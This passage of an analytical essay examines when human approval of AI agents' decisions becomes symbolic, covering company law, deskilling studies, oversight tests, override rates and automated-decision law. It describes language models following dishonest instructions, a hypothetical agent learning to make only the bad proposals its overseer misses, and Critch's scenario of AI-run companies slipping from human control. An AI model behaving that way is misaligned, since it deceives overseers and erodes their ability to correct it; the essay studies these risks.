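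By choosing a goal, people can get a dishonest result without asking for a lie. In further experiments, people gave written instructions to a human or a language model. They didn't always ask the model to cheat more than the human, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings built into the system usually reduced this without eliminating it. The increase in cheating therefore seems to come partly from vague instructions and partly from an agent that doesn't refuse.

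A pricing executive who tells an agent to maximise margin is in a similar position. She may never ask it to mislead customers about a discount, and if it does, she can truthfully say that it wasn't her idea. She would lose that excuse if she checked the plan. The experiments involved small sums and no real victims, so they can't show how many executives would behave like this, but they show why people don't always want more information.

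### What company law asks of directors

Krafton's case was about a contract, so the court didn't have to decide whether a company's leaders breach their duties by relying on a chatbot. The general rules on relying on advisers, which are much older, allow directors to approve proposals they haven't worked out themselves.

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on any other person the company has chosen with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's expert competence.

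An AI system doesn't fit this list easily, because it isn't an officer, an employee or, on the usual reading, a person. A board would probably have a better claim to protection if an officer presented the agent's analysis and took responsibility for it. The section protects only directors, so the pricing executive couldn't rely on it unless she sat on the board.

Putting an officer between the agent and the board may not be enough either. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by its chief executive. They had seen no valuation study, and he hadn't properly read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. They couldn't rely on his talk as a report, because he didn't know enough about the deal. An officer who reads out an AI agent's conclusions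 without understanding them would be in much the same position.

*Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a severance payment at Disney, lists ways to defeat a board's claim that it relied on an expert. A shareholder can show, for example, that the directors didn't rely on the expert, had no reasonable belief in the expert's competence, chose the expert carelessly, or missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse it. Applying these tests to an AI agent would presumably mean asking whether the company had evaluated it on the kind of decision it advised on.

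British law puts more emphasis on the director's own judgement. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may take advice and delegate, but the court in *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), a case that arose after a single trader brought down Barings Bank, held that they must still supervise the work and know enough about the business to do so. Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and assessed the advice independently. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the court found against directors who had approved accounts that classified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside accountants had prepared the accounts, but the court expected the directors to read them and notice an error they knew enough to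 recognise.

Directors can satisfy all of these rules without having real authority. The rules require something closer to deference, plus enough understanding to notice when something is badly wrong. A director who approves an AI agent's plan without reading it or knowing how well the agent has performed probably falls short in all three countries.

The personal consequences for directors are often mild, however. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, and most large companies have done so.

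AI may also make it easier for a board to look careful. Courts judge a board's care largely by its process, including how long it deliberated and what documents it had. A forty-page analysis used to be reasonable evidence that somebody had spent weeks on the question. An agent can now write one in minutes, along with a list of objections and a record of the discussion, so a long file is no longer good evidence that any director understood the decision.

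## How approval turns into abdication, and how to detect it

An executive who audits the pricing agent's plans and can restore the old prices overnight is deferring to the agent. Ten years later, she may be following the same approval procedure even though nobody in the company can still tell a good plan from a bad one.

### How checking gets harder as people do less of it

Checking a plan takes skill, records and staff, and all of these tend to decline when people stop checking. Analysts who no longer build price plans forget what a sensible one looks like. The chain stops keeping notes that only the analysts read, such as which price rises led to complaints. When an analyst leaves, her manager sees little reason to replace her. The next check takes more effort as a result, so the executive checks even less.

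The following numbers illustrate how this could develop. They aren't an estimate, because nobody has measured how quickly it happens. As before, the agent is always informed (e = 1), congruence is 0.8, and the executive's best plan is worth 1 to her. Her checking costs (c/2)E², where c measures how hard checking is, and she does best to choose

E = (1 − α)/c = 0.2/c

With c at 2, E is 0.10. Suppose that c then grows each year by a quarter of the share of plans that nobody checks:

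next year's c = c × [1 + 0.25 × (1 − E)]

In the first year, 90% of plans go unchecked, so c rises by 22.5% to 2.45, and E falls to 0.082.

| Years | Difficulty of checking, c | Checking effort E | Her payoff with the agent | Her payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.810 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0.082 | 0.808 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 3.01 | 0.066 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 5.69 | 0.035 | 0.804 | 0.088 |
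| 10 | 16.96 | 0.012 | 0.801 | 0.029 |

Over ten years, her payoff falls by about 1%, which she would hardly notice in the accounts, while the amount she could earn without the agent falls by almost 90%.

This matters most when something changes. Suppose the company adopts a new strategy but the agent's objective stays the same, so congruence drops to 0.5 without the executive realising it. If she still checked one plan in ten, it would take five years on average for a check to reveal a plan she would have rejected. At the checking rate she has reached after ten years, it would take about 42 years, unless she noticed the problem sooner because profits fell.

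An executive who foresaw all this might still do little to prevent it. If she were certain that congruence would stay at 0.8, her checking would be worth only 0.01 per quarter. The ability to check is valuable mainly as insurance against a change in the agent or in her own aims, and people often neglect insurance when nothing has gone wrong for years.

The illustration also assumes that skill never recovers. If checking 8% of plans maintained it, and checking more improved it, an executive who started at 10% would get better at checking and do more of it every year, while one who started at 7% would drift towards zero. AI tools might also make checking easier, so c could fall even as the staff forget how to do the work by hand, but the executive would then depend on those tools instead.

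The decline can begin before an agent is good enough to do the work. Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Students who expect agents to set prices may train for something else, and the chain then struggles to hire anyone who could check a price plan.

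Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a similar process in public offices as "failure by success". Early efficiency gains encourage an office to use AI more widely, and the office gradually loses the expertise it would need to take the work back. They also tested how people in the United Kingdom react to descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that the change would be hard to reverse, or that decisions would be hard to understand or challenge, both fell sharply. These results are evidence of how people feel about such dependence, not of whether any office has become dependent.

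### Evidence that people lose skills

Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automated industrial plants rely on human operators to step in when something goes wrong, but operators who rarely run the plant lose the skill to do so.

The best-known evidence about current AI comes from colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date. The study compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI during the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

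Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI afterwards. The fall was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as their workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

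The results with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of these examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced, although this difference wasn't significant after adjustment. They may have come to rely on a system that missed things they would once have seen, but a heavier workload or different patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates there may have returned to a more normal level. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

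The doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average, so they probably didn't forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused. If so, the study is better evidence of lost attention than of lost skill. The executive would miss bad plans in either case, but she could probably recover her attention faster than her skill.

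*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
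|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may be temporary. However, AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had little opportunity to lose skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

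Other studies of colonoscopy are fairly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over about three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved later performance, but it included only six doctors.

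*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skills through using AI. In a survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

These studies cover a task that doctors perform by eye, many times a week. A pricing executive judges a plan four times a year and may go years without examining one closely, so her skill could decline more than the doctors'. The effect of losing staff and records is less uncertain, since a chain that has dismissed its analysts can't ask them to check a plan, even if they still know how.

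### From one company to a whole economy

Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can function without human work and thought.
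3. If AI systems replace much of this work and thought, people will lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where the economy or the state already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others. For example, companies can use their profits to shape laws and public opinion.
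6. If people lose influence in all these areas together, they could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect events, and perhaps eventually the means to survive.

They support the second claim with figures for the United States, where about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. For the third, they point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and so have less reason to answer to their citizens. Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that lets AI systems decide.

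Under this argument, people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions and none sought power. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep many of their formal rights, with politicians still passing laws that AI systems have drafted and explained to them. People might also stay rich for a long time through shares or state benefits while their influence declined.

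Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a more concrete scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that recommends management decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and in time it replaces managers at every level, including chief executives. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

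Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its sector. But its exact objective lies in the parameters of software that developers trained early on, and nobody can read it. People get many cheap goods, so regulators find no harm that would justify intervening. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time it becomes clear that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live.

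The boards in this scenario have abdicated, but four conditions must hold at once for that to happen. Automation must give companies a large advantage, automated companies must be able to supply one another, their objectives must differ from what people want, and nobody must discover this in time. The last two seem the most doubtful. If the software's objectives matched its owners' and it protected everyone else's basic interests, companies could automate completely without causing the disaster.

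One objection to both arguments is that competition also rewards companies for catching errors. In the earlier examples, checking added only 0.01 to the executive's payoff when a wrong plan earned nothing, but about 0.06 when a wrong plan lost nine times what a right one gained. A company that never checked would do noticeably worse than its rivals in the second case.

The strength of this effect depends on how often errors ruin a company. Suppose that careful companies stay the same size, while careless ones save the cost of checking and grow by 2% a year. If one careless company in a hundred fails each year because of an error, 90% are left after ten years, each 22% larger, so the group as a whole has grown by about 10%. If three in a hundred fail each year, the group shrinks by about 10%. Competition therefore favours checking when errors cost the company more than the checks do. It does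 little to protect customers or neighbours who can't make the company pay for harming them.

Owners can also replace a system that serves them badly, and vendors competing for their business have reason to offer systems that do what customers ask. This makes the scenario less likely for companies with attentive owners. But the owners first have to notice the problem, and buying another agent doesn't bring back the staff who could judge whether it is better. Critch also argues that the pressure comes from competition, so if one company changed course, another would take its place.

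A third possibility is that people keep the power to set aims even if AI systems do everything else. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition would largely dictate those aims, because a board that told its agent to put customers first might lose to one that didn't. Boards have always faced this pressure, but even the most ruthless company needed people to work for it and buy its products, which limited how far it could act against people in general. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this limit. Whether it would depends on how completely AI replaces human workers and customers, which nobody knows yet.

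*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while humans gradually lose influence. If progress stalled while people were still better at important tasks, companies and states would continue to need them.

Each step in these arguments is possible, but the conclusion requires all of them, so it is much less certain than the claim that one executive could lose control of her prices. To find out whether the process has begun, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. That share would be hard to measure in practice, because a person may have signed every one of them.

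### Four tests of control

The pricing executive can use four questions to test whether she still has effective control.

| Question | How she could find out |
|---|---|
| Would the outcome change if her aims changed? | Tell a copy of the agent that keeping customers now matters twice as much, and compare the plans |
| Would she notice a bad proposal? | Have somebody hide wrong prices in a plan, and count how many she finds |
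| Could she stop it in time? | Rehearse a reversal, and time it from the first alarm until every store has its old prices back |
| Could she run the activity another way? | Let people set the prices in a few stores for a month |

These four tests measure what she could do, so she can pass them all even in a quarter when she signs the plan unread.

If the plan changes when an executive changes her instructions, the agent is following her aims. But she may have formed those aims from the agent's reports. If she cares little about customer complaints because the agent never mentions any, she would pass this test without having judged the matter for herself.

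Growing dependence on the agent can also make it harder for the principal to overrule it, even if she is as good as ever at checking its plans. When the agent acts first, under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, she reverses its decision only if she gains more than the reversal costs. Suppose three bad plans would lose the chain 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and a reversal costs 0.3. She would reverse the two worst. If suppliers and stores then link their own systems to the agent's prices, a reversal might cost 0.8, and she would reverse only the worst plan.

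Switching to another vendor's agent counts as running the activity another way only if someone can tell whether the replacement works. In the illustration of declining skill, the executive's payoff without the agent fell from 0.25 to 0.03. She would therefore gradually fail this test, even though her results with the agent looked almost unchanged.

Philosophers have proposed a different standard, meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to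 understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Tracking resembles the test of whether the outcome follows the executive's aims, but is broader because the reasons being tracked can be those of designers or society. An agent that refuses to deceive customers because its vendor trained it that way may satisfy tracking even if the executive wanted the deception. Tracing overlaps with the test of whether the executive would notice a bad proposal, since someone who understands the system is more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

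Neither condition requires that anyone can stop the system at the last moment. An agent could follow the right reasons, and its designers could accept responsibility for it, even if the executive could not halt a price change or set prices without the agent. She might also pass all four tests while nobody accepted responsibility for the agent's effects. Meaningful human control is mainly a standard for moral responsibility, while the four tests measure her practical power over the outcome.

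Practical power is closer to what Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call effective human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To intervene, people need to understand when action is necessary and have the means to take it. An organisation that gives them responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an "illusion of human control".

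| Test | Meaningful human control | Gaube and colleagues | Wuttke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her aims affect the outcome | Tracking | – | – |
| She would notice a bad proposal | Partly tracing | Monitoring and error detection | Assessability |
| She could stop it in time | – | Intervention | Partly contestability |
| She could run the activity another way | – | Handover to people | Dependency |

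The entries in the last two columns are only approximate matches. For instance, Wuttke and colleagues' contestability means having a way to challenge a decision, but a challenge may take far longer than the executive has before new prices go live. Neither framework has a separate test for whose aims the system serves. That would be a serious gap for the pricing agent, because an overseer could prevent every accident while the agent pursued a strategy the company had dropped years ago.

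### Why override rates mislead

Excellent checking and hardly any checking can produce the same override rate, so a company can't judge how well its staff check the agent's work just by counting how often they overrule it, though it might prefer that simpler measure.

Suppose one company's AI system makes a bad proposal in 2% of cases, and its staff catch every one. Another company's system makes a bad proposal in 10% of cases. Its staff catch only one in ten of these, and they also mistakenly overrule some good proposals, amounting to 1% of all proposals.

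| Per 1,000 proposals | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Bad proposals overruled | 20 | 10 |
| Good proposals overruled | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Bad proposals that go ahead | 0 | 90 |

Both companies would report an override rate of 2%. A regulator who required at least 5% would force the careful company's staff to reject 30 good proposals per 1,000.

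Hiding known errors among the proposals shows the difference between the two companies. If each company hides 50, the careful staff find all 50 and the careless staff find about five. Even ten planted errors are enough to rule out a catch rate below 74%, with 95% confidence, if the staff find them all.

The company can also use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors its staff have missed. Suppose the careless company reviews its 20 overrulings and finds that ten of them were correct. Its staff caught one in ten of the planted errors. If they caught natural errors at the same rate, there were about 100 in total, and about 90 went ahead. Software testers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Airports test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

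The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. The number of planted errors matters too, because people look less carefully for things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A company that plants many errors may therefore make its staff more alert during the test than they are on a normal day.

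The pricing executive sees only four plans a year, but each contains several hundred price changes. Somebody could test her review by planting five wrong prices in each plan and removing them before the plan goes live. Some should be obvious mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. Others should suit the agent's objective but not hers, such as a price rise that increases next quarter's margin but drives away regular customers. If she catches only the obvious mistakes, she is checking the plan for errors, and her own aims have little effect on it.

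Override rates also leave out the proposals that subordinates hold back because they expect a refusal, the self-censorship that Aghion and Tirole warn about. A well-informed boss may therefore have much control without overruling anyone.

An AI agent could produce the same pattern if its developer trained it on past approvals. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 proposals are bad for the executive, and she catches 60 of them. After training, the agent stops making the kinds of proposals she rejects. If it has learned what she wants, it makes 1,000 good proposals. If it has learned only what she notices, it may keep making the 40 bad proposals she missed and replace the 60 she caught with either good proposals or bad ones she can't detect. Her override rate falls from 6% to zero in all three cases. Planting errors would show how much she can detect, but somebody would still have to examine a sample of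 approved proposals in depth to find out how many were bad.

Aghion and Tirole suggest other ways to find out who has real authority. One is to check whom past decisions benefited. For the pricing agent, this means counting how often margin and how often customer loyalty prevailed in past plans where the two conflicted. Another is to see whom people try to win over. If suppliers who used to take the executive to lunch now rewrite their product data to suit the agent, they probably believe that the agent sets the prices.

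## What the law counts as a human decision

Company law lets directors rely on advice without working through it themselves, but shareholders at least vote for the directors. People who lose a loan, a job or a hospital bed because of a computer's recommendation usually had no say in who would decide. Many of the laws that protect them either apply only if a machine made the decision or require a person to make it. Courts therefore have to determine whether the person who signed actually made the decision.

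### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

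The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way round the rule, which is to have an employee make the last click. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, drew a similar line between its score and the lender's decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

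The German court hearing the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it weren't, nobody would have to give OQ a useful explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

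This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction, since the bank has formal authority and the agency has real authority. The bank didn't know what went into the score, which is better evidence that it wasn't making its own decisions than the refusals are, because a bank that investigated every applicant thoroughly might refuse the same people. The CJEU didn't specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for its ruling to apply, so it is unclear whether the ruling would cover a bank that read every application and still refused 70% of people with low scores.

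Under the judgment, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

Article 22 wouldn't help anyone challenge the pricing executive's plan, because a shelf price that is the same for everybody isn't a decision about an individual. It could apply if her agent also decided which customers may buy on credit.

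### Human review of drivers' dismissals

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber had its own people review the software's output. Its systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber closed their accounts. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court at first accepted these as human decisions because Uber said that a specialist team investigated each flag and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

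The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what those employees were able to do. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber did not show meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information or the authority to change the outcome. According to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, the court found that the reviews weren't "much more than a purely symbolic act".

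(A summary by WageIndicator says that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That was the District Court's conclusion, and Fountain Court reports that the appeal court overturned it.)

Requiring two employees to agree adds little protection if both see only the fraud flag, because the second has no more reason to question it than the first. The court asked what information and authority the reviewers had. These questions resemble two of the tests of control described earlier: whether a person would notice a bad proposal and whether she could stop it. The court also put the burden of proof on the company, which knows what its reviewers saw.

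The same rulings also entitled drivers to an explanation of automated decisions other than dismissals, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that trade secrecy wasn't a valid reason for withholding relevant information. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying, plus €4,000 for each further day.

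### What has changed in the EU and Britain

Article 22 has not changed since these courts applied it, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would remove what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions.

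The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied this to the Uber case. Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, without having to claim that its employees made the decisions. The drivers could still have asked for human intervention, but only after losing their accounts.

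The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also seems to preserve the right, but it still allows a company to automate a decision that a person could have made. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position.

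Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

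This makes the test more explicit, but less now depends on it. The Act keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, a company may let software decide alone as long as it informs the people affected, hears their objections, and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. An employer in Uber's position would therefore have less reason to pretend that its reviewers made the decisions.

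### What the EU AI Act expects of overseers

Data-protection courts assess human involvement after somebody complains. The EU's AI Act tries to ensure it in advance for uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, and the pricing of life and health insurance. (An agent that sets shelf prices isn't on the list.)

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority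 and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties cover most of what was missing in the Uber case. The weakest part is probably awareness of automation bias. In a 2010 review of research on human use of automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent the bias, and that experts show it too. An overseer who knows about the bias may therefore still approve a wrong recommendation.

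In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to do the oversight such policies require. The policies can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto its overseers. Green was writing about governments, and his evidence predates current AI systems, but the longer and more persuasive explanations these systems produce are unlikely to make an overseer's job easier.

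Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but on 29 June the EU adopted the AI part of its omnibus package, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

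### American health insurers

American health insurers often have to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and their contracts or regulations usually say that a doctor makes this decision. Two lawsuits from 2023 claim that software made it instead.

The first concerns UnitedHealth, which offers Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the federal health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compared a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient would need care in a nursing facility or at home after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued, alleging that the company used these estimates to overrule patients' own doctors and cut off care too early.

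The complaint says that the program has an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten denials are reversed when patients appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The true share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody has looked at the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high. The health research organisation KFF found that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance, and more than 80% of these appeals succeeded at least partly.

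Other evidence comes from outside the case. STAT News, a health news site, reported from internal documents that naviHealth expected its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase may have had other causes, and a refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The staff target is stronger evidence, if STAT's account is right, because it would have given staff a reason to stick to the estimate even when they had information about the patient that the program lacked.

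UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program to decide about coverage. It says the estimates help staff and families plan a patient's care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A doctor may well have signed every refusal, but the question is whether that doctor would have noticed if the estimate was wrong and been free to act. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let two contract claims go ahead. One issue is whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. The judge didn't rule on whether the allegations are true.

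The other lawsuit, against Cigna, concerns a much simpler program called PxDx, which compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor can't open a patient's file in that time, so the average time is much better evidence of how closely the doctors checked than an approval rate would be.

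Cigna says that PxDx is a sorting tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine services, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. These points may be right, though patients can still end up with the bill. A doctor who had carefully validated the list of codes might have good reason to approve its results in bulk, and would then be deferring to the list rather than abdicating the decision. But that wouldn't help Cigna if the plan required a doctor to decide whether each patient's treatment was necessary. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed, including ones based on this requirement. That decision also came before any trial of the facts.

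Several states have since passed laws about who may refuse care.

| State | Main rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and AI tools must take account of the individual patient | January 2025 |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part, though insurers may use one for administration or to detect fraud | September 2025 |
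| Arizona | A medical director must review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | July 2026 |

A rule that a doctor must decide would hardly have changed the process at Cigna, where doctors were already signing the refusals. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing this problem because it covers how the doctor reaches the decision. But none of the three laws sets a minimum review time. To find out whether the doctor's judgement was independent, a regulator would need records of what the doctor opened and for how long.

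Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or the plans that large employers fund themselves, so the state laws wouldn't protect the patients in the nH Predict case. Medicare itself requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a health professional with relevant expertise review any refusal on medical grounds.

### Who should be liable

A court that finds a person's approval was symbolic must still decide who should pay for the harm. Aghion and Tirole mention the view that whoever holds real authority should be liable. The SCHUFA judgment is a step in this direction, since it places duties on the agency whose score determines the outcome. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a company selling software for screening job applicants could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, because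 the employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

An AI system has no money and isn't a legal person, so when it has real authority over a decision, in practice only the company that developed it or the one that uses it can be held liable. Air Canada tried to avoid paying a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, partly by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

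Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains the risk of blaming whoever is nearest to the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

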